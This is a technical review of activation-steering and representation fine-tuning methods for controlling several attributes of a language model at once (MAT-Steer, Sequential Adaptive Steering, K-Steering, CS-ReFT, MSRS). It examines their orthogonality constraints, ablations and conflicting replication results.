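$$L_{\text{ortho}} = \sum_t \sum_{t' \neq t} \cos(\theta_t, \theta_{t'})^2$$

Because the cosine is squared, vectors that point in opposite directions are penalised as much as vectors that point the same way. Activations have far more dimensions than there are attributes, so a strict constraint would have been feasible, but Nguyen and colleagues chose a penalty because related attributes may work better with some overlap. A penalty lets two vectors keep a shared component if the improvement in alignment outweighs the added penalty. This is a sensible precaution, given that the speech model in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* lost almost all the anger in its speech when Kuli removed the component that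 four emotions shared.

The orthogonality penalty they chose is mild. They tried weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept $\lambda_{\text{ortho}} = 0.1$, the smallest nonzero value. At that weight, three vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.5 would add only 0.15 to the loss. The two gate terms got weights of 0.9 on the question-answering tasks. The terms are on different scales, so these weights don't measure importance directly, but the search gave no reason to use a larger orthogonality weight.

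One reason may be that the alignment term already discourages interference. The function $f$ adds the vectors for all attributes, so if the bias vector pushes an untruthful example away from the truthful ones, the alignment loss for truthfulness rises. Training can correct this by changing the bias vector or closing its gate, whether or not the bias and truthfulness vectors are orthogonal.

### What the orthogonality penalty adds

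The main test used three multiple-choice datasets: TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), Toxigen (toxicity) and BBQ (social bias). The table gives the scores for Llama 3.1 8B. DPO trains a model's weights on preferred and rejected answers, and LITO is a steering method designed for truthfulness.

| Method | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 49.91 | 48.10 | 51.77 |
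| DPO | 56.10 | 55.94 | 57.51 |
| LITO | 58.63 | 54.08 | 58.14 |
| MAT-Steer | 61.94 | 57.59 | 60.32 |

MAT-Steer improved all three attributes at once, by 8.6 to 12 points, and also ranked first on Qwen 2.5 7B and the chat version of Llama 3.1. With a tenth of the training examples, it scored about 60 on TruthfulQA, higher than DPO did with all of them.

Nguyen and colleagues tested which parts mattered by adding terms to the alignment objective one at a time and by removing them one at a time from the full method.

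| Term | TruthfulQA, alignment plus this term | TruthfulQA, full method without this term |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | 54.37 | 59.69 |
| Gates shut on desirable activations | 55.48 | 57.37 |
| Sparse gates on undesirable activations | 56.73 | 58.08 |
| Rescaling to the original norm | not reported | 59.88 |

Alignment alone scored 53.82, and adding the orthogonality penalty raised that by 0.55 points. Removing the penalty from the full method lowered the score by 2.25 points, less than removing either gate term did, and the method still beat LITO without it. Most of MAT-Steer's advantage therefore doesn't depend on orthogonality.

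This ablation covers only truthfulness. The penalty is meant to stop one attribute's vector from interfering with another attribute, so the informative test would compare all three scores, and the cosines between the trained vectors, with and without the penalty.

Adding a fourth task gives better evidence on interference. When the researchers included OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the average score on the original three tasks fell by 0.32 points for MAT-Steer, 1.12 for LITO and 2.74 for ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning scored slightly higher than MAT-Steer on the new task, at 77.92 against 77.46.

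The gates also seem to respond to the right attribute. On 100 toxic sentences from another dataset, the toxicity gate averaged 0.61 and the other gates 0.14. On 100 neutral sentences, they averaged 0.08 and 0.12. A comparison meant to show that the choice of tokens matters is less reliable. It is labelled as Llama 3.1 8B, but its unsteered scores are identical to those reported elsewhere for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the rows probably mix two models.

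A truthful answer can easily be unbiased and polite too, so nothing here required raising one attribute while lowering a related one. Each question also tests only one attribute, and no answer had to show all three.

The free-text evaluation also combined several attributes into one score. The answers in HelpSteer have human ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-4o scored new answers on all five, and the answer with the higher average won. MAT-Steer won 55.8% of comparisons with LITO and 71.6% with Inference-Time Intervention. An average can hide a loss on one attribute, and this one was higher for more verbose answers, other scores being equal.

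### Sequential Adaptive Steering: fitting vectors to shifted activations

Hoppe and colleagues' method contains no penalty on overlap. It makes the disturbance from earlier vectors part of the training data for later ones:

1. For each personality trait, choose the layer where a projection best separates high examples from low ones. The measure is the Fisher ratio, the squared distance between the two group averages divided by the sum of the two variances.
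2. Fit a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on ordinary activations for the trait with the earliest layer. Its weights, scaled to length 1, become the steering vector.
3. Run the examples for the next trait with the first vector switched on at random strengths. Fit the second classifier on these shifted activations together with unshifted ones.
4. Continue in the same way, with all the earlier vectors acting.

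The random strengths are unrelated to the label, so if an earlier vector moves the activations by an unpredictable amount along some direction, a classifier that relies on that direction makes mistakes. Training therefore favours a vector with only a small component along that direction.

A simplified case shows how far this goes. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the averages for high and low examples, and let $s$, of length 1, be the direction of the shift. Suppose ordinary activations vary equally in every direction, with variance 1, and the random strengths add variance $\tau^2$ along $s$. The best linear classifier then points along

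$$v \propto \delta - \frac{\tau^2}{1 + \tau^2}\,(\delta \cdot s)\,s$$

This has the same form as partial projection, with the fraction $\rho$ set by how much the strengths vary. If the shifts add as much variance as was already there, $\rho$ is 0.5, and a cosine of 0.87 between the trait and the shift falls only to 0.66. If they add nine times as much, $\rho$ is 0.9 and the cosine falls to 0.17, but it stays above zero however much variance they add.

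As in Gram-Schmidt, the first vector stays unchanged and the later ones adapt. A developer who adds a trait at an early layer would have to refit every vector after it.

### Orthogonal, or only robust?

Hoppe and colleagues say that this procedure effectively orthogonalises the vectors. They support this with heatmaps of the cosines between the vectors for the Big Five traits in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B. Vectors fitted in sequence overlap much less than vectors fitted independently, which overlap noticeably for traits such as extraversion and openness. The heatmaps are evidence of reduced overlap but not of exact orthogonality, which the simplified case wouldn't predict either.

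Comparing each new vector with the measured shift at its own layer would be a more direct test than taking the cosine between two steering vectors. The vectors act at different layers, and the layers in between change the first edit before it reaches the second. Training makes the second vector insensitive to the shift that reaches its layer, which may point in a different direction from the first vector. The second vector could therefore be robust to the shift and still overlap with the first vector, or be orthogonal to the first vector and not robust.

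Another useful control would be to fit the vectors independently, make them orthogonal with Löwdin's method, and steer with the results. If they worked as well as the sequential vectors, overlap would be the main problem and the shifted training data would be unnecessary.

In the earlier comparison, sequential fitting moved all three traits as intended, while independent fitting hardly moved them. In the same ablation, a version with randomly chosen layers also left the traits close to their unsteered scores, with extraversion at 3.30 (unsteered 3.50), neuroticism at 2.92 (2.88) and agreeableness at 3.83 (4.00). It still raised perplexity about as much as the full method did. The method therefore needed both sequential fitting and the right choice of layers.

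The independent baseline looks poorly tuned. Hoppe and colleagues set a limit of 50% on the rise in perplexity, but the independent vectors raised it by 173%, compared with 46% for the full method. At weaker strengths, the independent vectors would have produced more coherent text, though they would probably have moved the traits even less. Sequential fitting does better throughout a plot of trait score against perplexity, but in their conference poster Hoppe and colleagues describe the plot as a sweep of a single probe, so it provides little evidence about three traits at once.

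The test was also narrow. All three models had the same target personality, and the main plot omits independent steering on the grounds that the text collapses first. The model described itself in answers of at most 20 tokens. That is too short for the 44 answers the published prompt calls for at once, so the researchers presumably asked for them one by one.

Some of the answers are caricatures. When asked whether it has few artistic interests, the steered model described itself as "a total diva" who must be the star of the show. That answer is extraverted, but the item is meant to measure openness, and the judge had to score it for openness. Short self-descriptions like these don't show whether the three traits would stay under control in a long conversation. Hoppe and colleagues expect a limit on the number of traits, because each additional one lowers the strength at which the others can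 be safely applied.

### K-Steering: a direction computed for each activation

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, question the assumption that an attribute has one direction that works everywhere. They train a single classifier for all the attributes, a small network with two hidden layers of 256 units. It reads an activation $h$ and outputs a score $g_k(h)$ for each attribute $k$. To steer towards the attributes in a set $T^+$ and away from those in $T^-$, K-Steering computes

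$$L(h) = -\text{mean}_{k \in T^+}\, g_k(h) + \text{mean}_{k \in T^-}\, g_k(h), \qquad h' = h - \alpha \nabla L(h)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(h)$ is the direction in which a small change to $h$ increases $L$ fastest, so moving $h$ against it raises the wanted scores and lowers the unwanted ones. The method can repeat this for several steps, with a smaller $\alpha$ each time.

If the classifier were linear, with $g_k(h) = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, the gradient would be the same for every $h$ and K-Steering would add an average of fixed vectors. With a non-linear classifier, the direction for "casual" can differ between a medical answer and a recipe.

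However, a single step still has the problems of adding fixed vectors. Since $L$ is made of averages, its gradient is an average of the separate gradients for each attribute at $h$. If two gradients partly oppose each other, they cancel to that extent. K-Steering can account for the combined effect only from the second step, when it recomputes the gradient at the new activation. The main experiment used one step at one layer.

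### ToneBank and the test of K-Steering

Oozeer and colleagues point out that earlier datasets, including those used for MAT-Steer, test each attribute with separate questions. To test combinations within one answer, they used GPT-4o-mini to write ToneBank. Its questions cover 18 categories, such as parenting, personal finance and factual information, and each question suits a reply in any of five tones: expert, empathetic, cautious, casual or concise. Some tests add "helpful" as a sixth. A companion dataset, DebateMix, has 978 debate questions and ten rhetorical styles, such as appealing to precedent or conceding a minor point before moving to a stronger one.

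For each combination, the researchers set the steering strength to the largest value they found that kept the text coherent. They then used a second classifier, applied to the model's last layer, to measure how much steering raised the predicted probability of the target tones.

| Tones steered | Method | OLMo 2 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CAA | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
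| | K-Steering | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| 2 | CAA | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| | K-Steering | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 3 | CAA | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| | K-Steering | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

K-Steering beat CAA in eight of the nine comparisons. CAA did better with two tones in Mistral, although Oozeer and colleagues say K-Steering beat it everywhere. Both methods had little effect with three tones.

The measure also suits K-Steering, because the second classifier has the same design and training method as the one whose scores K-Steering raises, although it reads a different layer and was trained on different examples. A GPT-4o-mini judge provides a more independent check. The researchers used it on the 15 cases where the classifier showed the largest difference between the two methods, and it picked the same winner in 10. In the five cases with three attributes, it picked the same winner only twice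 and chose CAA in the other three. Agreement should have been most likely in these cases, so K-Steering's advantage on combinations of three is doubtful.

It also disappeared when both methods edited every layer. On six pairs of debate styles, with one style to raise and the other to lower, each method won twice and they tied twice. Taking more steps helped when $\alpha$ was small, but the text became incoherent when $\alpha$ was large. The best $\alpha$ varied with the layer used to train the classifier, from 0.7 at layer 4 to 25 at layer 27 in Llama 3.2 3B.

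For removing an attribute, K-Steering has a one-step variant. It takes the gradient $v$ of the unwanted attribute's score and reflects the activation:

$$h' = h - 2\,\frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\,v$$

This turns a projection of 2 into −2 and leaves the norm unchanged. The formula has no gate, so it also turns −2 into 2, which pushes an activation that already opposes the attribute towards it. The variant beat an ablation method based on CAA vectors for six of ten debate styles, but for none of the six tones.

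K-Steering needs much more computation than adding a vector, because it runs the classifier forwards and backwards for every token. For a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, one step takes roughly 2.2 million multiplications per token, about 500 times as many as scaling and adding one vector. This is only about 0.03% of the work that a 7-billion-parameter model does for each token. Preparation takes more work, because each new attribute requires a new classifier and each combination needs its own search for a steering strength.

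Ghasemi and colleagues got the opposite ranking on one of the same models, Llama 3.2 3B, and the same dataset, ToneBank. CAA raised the average rating for a single tone from 3.80 to 5.75, while K-Steering raised it only to 4.59. With three tones, K-Steering scored 4.96, below the unsteered model's 5.22. But they trained a weaker classifier, with 128 hidden units and 5 passes through the data, where the original had 256 and 30. They also searched strengths only up to 32, while the original typically used 1,024. In Qwen 2.5 7B, K-Steering changed neither the tone nor the coherence of the text, which suggests that the strengths they searched were too low to have an effect.

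### How MAT-Steer fared in other papers

The same has happened to MAT-Steer more often, because researchers use it as the standard trained baseline. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared it with MSRS, their own method based on shared and private subspaces, in *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models*. Ghasemi and colleagues compared it with ORBIT. In the table, the TruthfulQA and BBQ scores are out of 100. The refusal score is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and a judge rated the traits from 0 to 10.

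| Run by | Model | Measure | Unsteered | MAT-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 49.9 | 61.9 |
| | | BBQ | 51.8 | 60.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | TruthfulQA | 45.6 | 49.7 |
| | | BBQ | 60.8 | 62.2 |
| | | Refusal | 0.491 | 0.420 |
| | Qwen 2 7B | TruthfulQA | 45.4 | 49.5 |
| | | BBQ | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| | | Refusal | 0.384 | 0.429 |
| | Mistral 7B | TruthfulQA | 36.5 | 48.4 |
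| | | BBQ | 61.4 | 63.1 |
| | | Refusal | 0.631 | 0.644 |
| Ghasemi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Two traits | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| | | Three traits | 1.71 | 1.78 |

Truthfulness also improved in all three of Jiang and colleagues' models, and in Mistral the improvement was as large as in the original paper. The improvement on BBQ shrank from 8.6 points to between 0.7 and 1.7, perhaps partly because their models started about 10 points higher.

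Refusal fell from 0.491 to 0.420 in Llama 3 but improved in the other two models, so the drop isn't typical. It is still a serious failure for MAT-Steer, which is meant to prevent attributes from harming one another, if the method was set up properly. Jiang and colleagues describe the training settings for MSRS in their experimental setup but not for MAT-Steer, so poor tuning could also explain the drop.

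Their baselines are not entirely consistent either. With MAT-Steer, Llama 3 scored 3.63 for coherence on HelpSteer. That is an improvement on the unsteered model's score of 3.41 in the main results, but a decline from the 3.91 reported for the same unsteered model in an appendix.

Ghasemi and colleagues found that MAT-Steer hardly changed traits such as deception and humour, while CAA raised the average for two traits to 2.04 and ORBIT raised it to 3.08. Coherence under MAT-Steer was 97.8, almost the same as without steering, but CAA and ORBIT lowered it by 3 to 6 points. MAT-Steer may therefore have steered too weakly, and comparing the methods at equal coherence would be fairer.

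The HelpSteer comparison used the same model, 500 prompts and judge for all methods. ORBIT reportedly beat both MAT-Steer and MSRS on helpfulness and coherence, with shorter answers. But ORBIT left helpfulness at the unsteered level of 3.47, so MAT-Steer did no better on that attribute than the unsteered model. Jiang and colleagues, also using Llama 3 8B, had found a small rise in helpfulness, from 3.76 to 3.84.

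Even under this shared protocol, the training data differed. ORBIT used prompts written to bring out each attribute, whereas MAT-Steer learned from natural answers that people had rated, where the contrast is probably weaker. Nguyen and colleagues had trained MAT-Steer towards high verbosity, but Ghasemi and colleagues reversed this goal to reward short answers. They also chose MAT-Steer's steering strength using 48 of the test prompts, which if anything should have helped it.

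Ogasawara and colleagues couldn't reproduce MAT-Steer's data split for BBQ, so they quoted its published rise from 51.8 to 60.3. On their own split, unsteered Llama 3.1 8B already preferred the unbiased answer on 59.5% of items. Their best result of 72.0% therefore doesn't show that their method is better than MAT-Steer, since most of the difference from 60.3 could come from the different questions.

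MAT-Steer, MSRS, ORBIT and K-Steering each did best in the paper that introduced it, but MAT-Steer and K-Steering did much worse when competitors ran them, so these results don't reliably rank the methods. They don't even establish that training vectors to be orthogonal works better than adding ordinary ones. Nguyen and colleagues didn't include CAA among their baselines, and in the later papers CAA beat MAT-Steer on both trait tests and on BBQ in two of three models. To settle the question, someone with no stake in the result would need to compare the methods on a common data split, tuning each to the same level of coherence.

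## Giving each attribute its own subspace and routing between them

MAT-Steer and Sequential Adaptive Steering give each attribute a single vector, so an edit for truthfulness can only move an activation along one line. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) trains an edit inside a subspace of several dimensions, where the correction can differ from one activation to the next. Two later methods, CS-ReFT and MSRS, divide the editing among attributes and train a small network that selects which subspaces to use for each input.

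### Representation fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *ReFT*, freeze the model's weights and train a function that edits its activations. Their main version, LoReFT, is

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^T(Wh + b - Rh), \qquad RR^T = I$$

The $r$ rows of $R$ are orthonormal directions, and $Rh$ gives the activation's current coordinates along them. $Wh + b$ gives the target coordinates. The edit replaces the current coordinates with the targets and leaves everything orthogonal to the subspace unchanged. Ogasawara and colleagues also move activations to a target position, but their target depends only on the chosen strength. In LoReFT it also depends on the activation, so the same edit can change the activation a lot for a harmful request and hardly at all for a recipe.

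Training adjusts $R$, $W$ and $b$ on ordinary pairs of prompts and answers to make the desired answers more probable. With eight directions in Llama 2 7B, these parameters total 65,544 numbers. LoReFT edits only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, so it adds no computation while the model writes its answer.

Wu and colleagues compared LoReFT with simpler versions on arithmetic problems, using two sizes of Meta's original LLaMA. The table gives average accuracy over four tests.

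| Edit | Formula | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector | $h + R^Tb$ | 31.3 | 39.5 |
| Set fixed coordinates | $h + R^T(b - Rh)$ | 37.1 | 47.4 |
| LoReFT | $h + R^T(Wh + b - Rh)$ | 42.6 | 49.6 |
| LoReFT without orthonormal rows | same, with an unconstrained matrix for $R$ | 42.4 | 49.0 |

Adding $R^Tb$ is ordinary steering, because the vector is the same for every activation. Setting coordinates to fixed targets scored 6 to 8 points higher, and computing the targets from the activation, as LoReFT does, added another 2 to 5. LoReFT has twice as many trained parameters as the two simpler edits, which may explain part of its lead. Dropping orthonormality lowered scores by at most 0.6 points, which is within the variation between runs. Orthogonality therefore hardly matters for a single task, but it becomes useful when several attributes share $R$.

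### Why blocks of R keep their own coordinates

Suppose one set of rows, $R_1$, handles truthfulness and another, $R_2$, handles bias. All the rows are orthonormal, so $R_2R_1^T = 0$. After an edit with the truthfulness block, the bias coordinates are

$$R_2h' = R_2h + R_2R_1^T(W_1h + b_1 - R_1h) = R_2h$$

The bias coordinates stay the same however large the truthfulness edit is. This separates the two attributes more strongly than Ogasawara and colleagues' coordinates do, because their steering vectors still overlap inside the model.

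The guarantee limits which part of the activation each block can change, but not which parts its edit depends on. $W_2$ takes the whole activation as input, including the part that the truthfulness block controls. In the three-number model with $h = (2, 1, 3)$, suppose the truthfulness block controls the first number and the bias block controls the second, with a target of half the first number. The second number already equals its target of 1, but if the truthfulness block first raises the first number to 4, that target becomes 2. Computing both edits from the original activation and then adding them avoids this problem at that layer, but later layers still take both blocks as input together.

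Wu and colleagues tested the idea with eight directions in LLaMA 7B. They trained four on 1,000 English sentence openings with German endings and the other four on 1,000 examples of following instructions. Asked how to reduce air pollution, the model wrote a fragment of a German sentence with only the German directions switched on, and a list of suggestions in English with only the instruction directions on. With all eight on, it listed suggestions in German, although no training example had combined the two skills.

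They show only two such cases and don't compare them with overlapping blocks. Output language is also nearly unrelated to following instructions, and Kang and colleagues found that plain addition can combine language with conciseness. The demonstration is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that orthogonality made the combination work.

### CS-ReFT: a subspace for each skill and a router

Zhou and Arel (2025), in *Compositional Subspace Representation Fine-Tuning for Adaptive Large Language Models*, turn this idea into a method, CS-ReFT. An AI system called Zochi devised it, ran the experiments and wrote the paper, and people checked the results. Each skill $i$ has its own $R_i$, $W_i$ and $b_i$, and a router computes a gate $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1 for each skill:

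$$h' = h + \sum_i \alpha_i R_i^T(W_ih + b_i - R_ih)$$

The router is a two-layer network that takes the first token's activation as input. In the experiment, a gate opened fully if the router's output was above 0.5 and otherwise stayed closed. Training fits the router and the subspaces together, and can include a penalty for opening many gates.

Zhou and Arel trained four subspaces in Llama 2 7B and tested the model on AlpacaEval, which gives a model instructions and has a judge compare its answers with reference answers. The judge preferred CS-ReFT's answers 93.9% of the time, compared with 85.6% for LoReFT and 86.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

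That is a large improvement, but it provides little evidence about interference. AlpacaEval gives one overall score, so it can't show whether improving one skill harmed another. The four subspaces also had no assigned skills, and training could use them in any way. Zhou and Arel didn't test the method without the router or with overlapping subspaces, so the gain could come simply from having more trainable parameters than LoReFT.

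The method as described doesn't guarantee that different skills use separate subspaces. Each $R_i$ has orthonormal rows, but nothing in the loss makes the rows of $R_i$ orthogonal to those of $R_j$. If two skills learn the same direction, their edits add up. For example, if the current coordinate is 1 and both targets are 3, each edit adds 2, and the coordinate ends at 5.

The router would open the same gates for every prompt if the first token is always the same start-of-text marker, as it normally is. Attention in Llama 2 draws only on the current and earlier positions, so the first token's activation contains no information about the rest of the prompt. The router is also too large for the reported number of trained parameters, 0.0098% of the model. Its first layer maps 4,096 numbers to 2,048, which takes 8.4 million weights, or 0.12% of the model. Counting the router, CS-ReFT trains about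 as many parameters as LoRA, a standard method of adding small updates to a model's weights. Zhou and Arel report that it trains a twelfth as many.

### MSRS: shared and private subspaces

Multi-Subspace Representation Steering (MSRS), the method of Jiang and colleagues, addresses two weaknesses they see in this design. CS-ReFT gives every skill a subspace of the same size, although some attributes may need more directions than others. It also has no place for directions that several attributes can use. MSRS therefore builds one shared subspace and a private subspace for each attribute. In the version revised in April 2026, the construction has four steps:

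1. For each attribute $i$, average the activations near the end of its example texts. Place the averages $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$ side by side in a matrix.
2. Apply singular value decomposition, which finds orthonormal directions and ranks them by how much of the matrix they account for. Keep the top directions that together hold at least 60% of the total, or "energy". They form the shared basis $B_s$.
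3. Collect the activations of up to 1,000 examples of attribute $i$ in a matrix $H_i$. Subtract their projections onto the shared subspace and onto the private subspaces of all earlier attributes:

$$H_i^{\text{res}} = H_i - B_s^TB_sH_i - \sum_{k<i} B_k^TB_kH_i$$

4. Decompose what remains in the same way, and keep the top directions as the private basis $B_i$.

The subtractions make every private subspace orthogonal to the shared one and to the other private ones. As in Gram-Schmidt, the order matters.

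The method as described in the original 2025 version was weaker. It kept 90% of the energy. It built each private subspace from a single average, which can yield only one direction, so the private subspaces could not adapt in size. It also subtracted only the shared part, so the private subspaces could overlap.

### What raw activations can let in

Jiang and colleagues describe decomposing activation differences in their introduction, but their method section uses the raw activations, which still contain everything that CAA's subtraction would cancel.

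Suppose every activation contains a common part $c$ of length 10, which reflects things like the prompt format, and attribute $i$ adds a part $a_i$ of length 1, where all these parts are orthogonal. The averages for two attributes are $c + a_1$ and $c + a_2$. Their singular values are 14.2 and 1, so the first direction accounts for 93% of the sum and passes the 60% threshold alone. That direction is proportional to $2c + a_1 + a_2$ and has a cosine of 0.998 with $c$. The "shared" subspace would then mostly capture what all prompts have in common and very little of either attribute.

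The private subspaces have a similar weakness. The largest variations among 1,000 raw activations may come from the examples' topic, length or wording. If so, the subtraction in step 3 assigns those directions to whichever attribute comes first and removes them from the rest. Two subspaces can be orthogonal without either one capturing its attribute.

### The mask and the three loss terms

These bases are only a guide for training. MSRS learns its own $R$, with a shared block and one block per attribute, and a small network computes a mask from the activation:

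$$m(h) = \text{sigmoid}(\text{MLP}(h)), \qquad h' = h + R^T\,\text{diag}(m(h))\,(Wh + b - Rh)$$

Each entry of the mask lies between 0 and 1 and scales the edit along one row of $R$. In the default version, all the rows in a block get the same weight. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1L_{\text{reg}} + \lambda_2L_{\text{align}}$$

The task term is the usual penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. The other two terms shape the mask and the subspaces:

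$$L_{\text{reg}} = \|m(h) - m_{\text{prior}}\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{align}} = 1 - \frac{\langle R, S\rangle}{\|R\|\,\|S\|}$$

For a training example about bias, $m_{\text{prior}}$ is 1 for the shared and bias blocks and 0 for the others. $S$ stacks the shared and private bases. If $R$ and $S$ both have orthonormal rows, the alignment term is 1 minus the average cosine between matching rows. This term therefore pulls $R$ towards particular basis vectors, not just the right subspace. An $R$ with the same rows as $S$ in a different order would span the same subspace but still incur a large penalty.

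Jiang and colleagues chose $\lambda_1 = 0.3$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.5$. Across a grid of 20 combinations, the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model ranked the correct answer first varied only from 32.1% to 33.7%. The exact weights therefore matter little, but because no combination set either weight to zero, the results don't show whether the terms are needed.

MSRS has no equivalent of the strength $\alpha$. Once training ends, the activation alone determines the mask, just as the input alone determines the gates in CS-ReFT. A developer who wants more warmth and less sycophancy has to put that combination into the training data and can't adjust it afterwards.

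MSRS can also choose which prompt token to edit. For each attribute, it projects every token's activation onto that attribute's subspace and edits the token with the longest projection. This rule doesn't correct for the length of the activation, so a token with an unusually long activation may be chosen regardless of its meaning. In Llama 3 8B, choosing the token this way instead of always editing the last one raised the probability given to true answers on TruthfulQA from 52.7% to 56.3%. It also lowered the refusal score from 0.529 to 0.511, and the share of answers that a judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model from 0.36 to 0.32.

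### How well MSRS works

Jiang and colleagues' main results for Llama 3 are 56.3 on TruthfulQA (45.6 unsteered), 64.5 on BBQ (60.8) and 0.529 on refusal (0.491). No single setting produced this combination in the token comparison, where 56.3 came from the chosen token and 0.529 from the last token. Using a different setting for each pair of attributes is legitimate, because they trained separately for truthfulness with bias and for refusal with instruction-following, but it means the scores overstate what one edited model can do.

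The edited model also kept its general abilities. Its score rose from 0.801 to 0.839 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and from 0.655 to 0.657 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The MMLU scores by subject are unreliable, however. Steered Llama 3 and steered Qwen 2 have almost identical scores, including 0.567 in mathematics, where unsteered Llama 3 scored 0.430, so one row of the table is probably a copy of the other.

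Ghasemi and colleagues, a rival team, got worse results when they ran the released MSRS code on Llama 3 8B with the published layer and number of directions. They compared it with ORBIT on HelpSteer, where the goal was lower verbosity.

| Run by | Version | Helpfulness | Coherence | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Unsteered | 3.76 | 3.41 | 2.33 |
| | MSRS | 3.89 | 3.96 | 2.04 |
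| Ghasemi and colleagues | Unsteered | 3.47 | 3.68 | 2.71 |
| | MSRS | 3.26 | 3.48 | 2.71 |

MSRS improved all three attributes in its own paper, but in the tests by Ghasemi and colleagues it harmed two and left the third unchanged. Different prompts and judging may explain some of the gap, and they had an interest in ORBIT doing well. However, they used the original MSRS code and settings, so their result is stronger evidence against MSRS than a poor result from a reimplementation would be.

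### Separate blocks or one common space

Jiang and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on separation by comparing three ways to organise $R$. In the common space, training for every attribute updates the same directions. With separate blocks, the default, the mask assigns weights to each attribute's block and to the shared block. With individual weights, the mask weights each direction separately, and no direction belongs to a particular attribute. The TruthfulQA column averages two measures, the share of questions on which the model ranks the correct answer first and the probability it gives to all true answers.

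| Model | Organisation | TruthfulQA | BBQ | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Unsteered | 39.0 | 60.8 | 0.491 |
| | Common space | 39.5 | 63.7 | 0.451 |
| | Separate blocks | 42.5 | 63.7 (62.7 in an appendix) | 0.529 |
| | Individual weights | 43.1 | 64.6 | 0.527 |
| Qwen 2 7B | Unsteered | 35.9 | 63.8 | 0.384 |
| | Common space | 39.3 | 63.7 | 0.422 |
| | Separate blocks | 44.0 | 64.2 | 0.446 |
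| | Individual weights | 37.0 | 63.5 | 0.439 |
| Mistral 7B | Unsteered | 27.7 | 61.4 | 0.632 |
| | Common space | 40.0 | 61.5 | 0.669 |
| | Separate blocks | 41.3 | 64.4 | 0.693 |
| | Individual weights | 39.2 | 63.1 | 0.673 |

Separate blocks did better than the common space on truthfulness and refusal in all three models. In Llama 3, training in the common space lowered refusal below its unsteered level, the kind of damage that separation should prevent. On BBQ, separate blocks gave a clear gain only in Mistral.

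ReFT's formula gives $R$ orthonormal rows in all three versions, so this comparison tests the effect of changing which attributes can use each direction, not the effect of orthogonality. In Llama 3, the mask did just as well without fixed blocks, which suggests that using directions selectively mattered more than reserving them for particular attributes. In Qwen 2, reserving them was important, and individual weights did worse on truthfulness than the common space.

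### How much to share

Giving each attribute its own subspace worked better when the attributes also had a shared one. Jiang and colleagues varied the proportion of directions in the shared subspace and got the best results at about 20 to 40%, which is two or three directions out of eight.

This fits Kuli's speech-model experiment, in which removing the emotions' shared component left almost no anger. If truthfulness and fairness both depend on paying closer attention to the evidence in a question, training on both datasets can build that attention into a shared direction. Two strictly private subspaces are orthogonal and can't use the same direction, so each would have to produce it in a different way.

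The shared block can also reintroduce interference. It has a single set of target coordinates for each activation, and $m_{\text{prior}}$ switches it on for every attribute. If two attributes need opposite changes along a shared direction, training can only compromise between them or favour one. This conflict is likely when the goal is to raise one attribute and lower a related one.

In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues varied the energy threshold in step 2 from 40% to 80%. For truthfulness and bias in Llama 3 with eight directions, the average score was 48.8 at 40%, 51.4 at 50%, 51.9 at 60% and 50.1 at 80%. They conclude that lower thresholds leave the shared subspace too small. With two attributes, however, the matrix of averages has only two singular values, and the larger one always holds at least half of the total, so thresholds of 40% and 50% must select the same single direction.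 Either scores vary by 2.6 points from run to run, or the procedure differed from the description. Either way, the experiment gives little reason to prefer 60%.

### From one attribute to ten

Jiang and colleagues then increased the number of attributes from one to ten, adding goals such as safety, a human-like style and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table shows six of the ten scores. "Win rate" is the share of answers that the judge preferred to those of the older OpenAI model.

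| Attributes | Directions in total | TruthfulQA | BBQ | Win rate | Refusal | Coherence | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 36.6 | 60.8 | 0.12 | 0.491 | 3.41 | 70.3 |
| 1 | 4 | 43.5 | 64.8 | 0.35 | 0.531 | 3.91 | 75.2 |
| 2 | 8 | 43.1 | 64.6 | 0.36 | 0.530 | 3.96 | 74.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 40.5 | 63.0 | 0.33 | 0.530 | 3.85 | 73.1 |
| 6 | 18 | 38.5 | 62.4 | 0.23 | 0.517 | 3.73 | 72.2 |
| 8 | 21 | 37.9 | 62.0 | 0.12 | 0.509 | 3.60 | 71.7 |
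| 10 | 24 | 36.9 | 59.2 | 0.08 | 0.503 | 3.47 | 70.1 |

The gains are clear with two to four attributes and weaker with five to eight. With ten, BBQ, the win rate and GSM8K are all below their unsteered levels. The gains with five or more attributes may be smaller than they look, because the unsteered model averages 36.6 on TruthfulQA here but 39.0 in the comparison of organisations. Against a baseline of 39.0, steering that many attributes lowered the model's TruthfulQA score.

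Twenty-four directions are a tiny part of a 4,096-dimensional space, so the model still has room for orthogonal subspaces. Jiang and colleagues trace the growing interference to the shared subspace, which they say the strongest attributes come to dominate. But as competition between attributes increased, each attribute's capacity also shrank, from 4 directions to 2.4.

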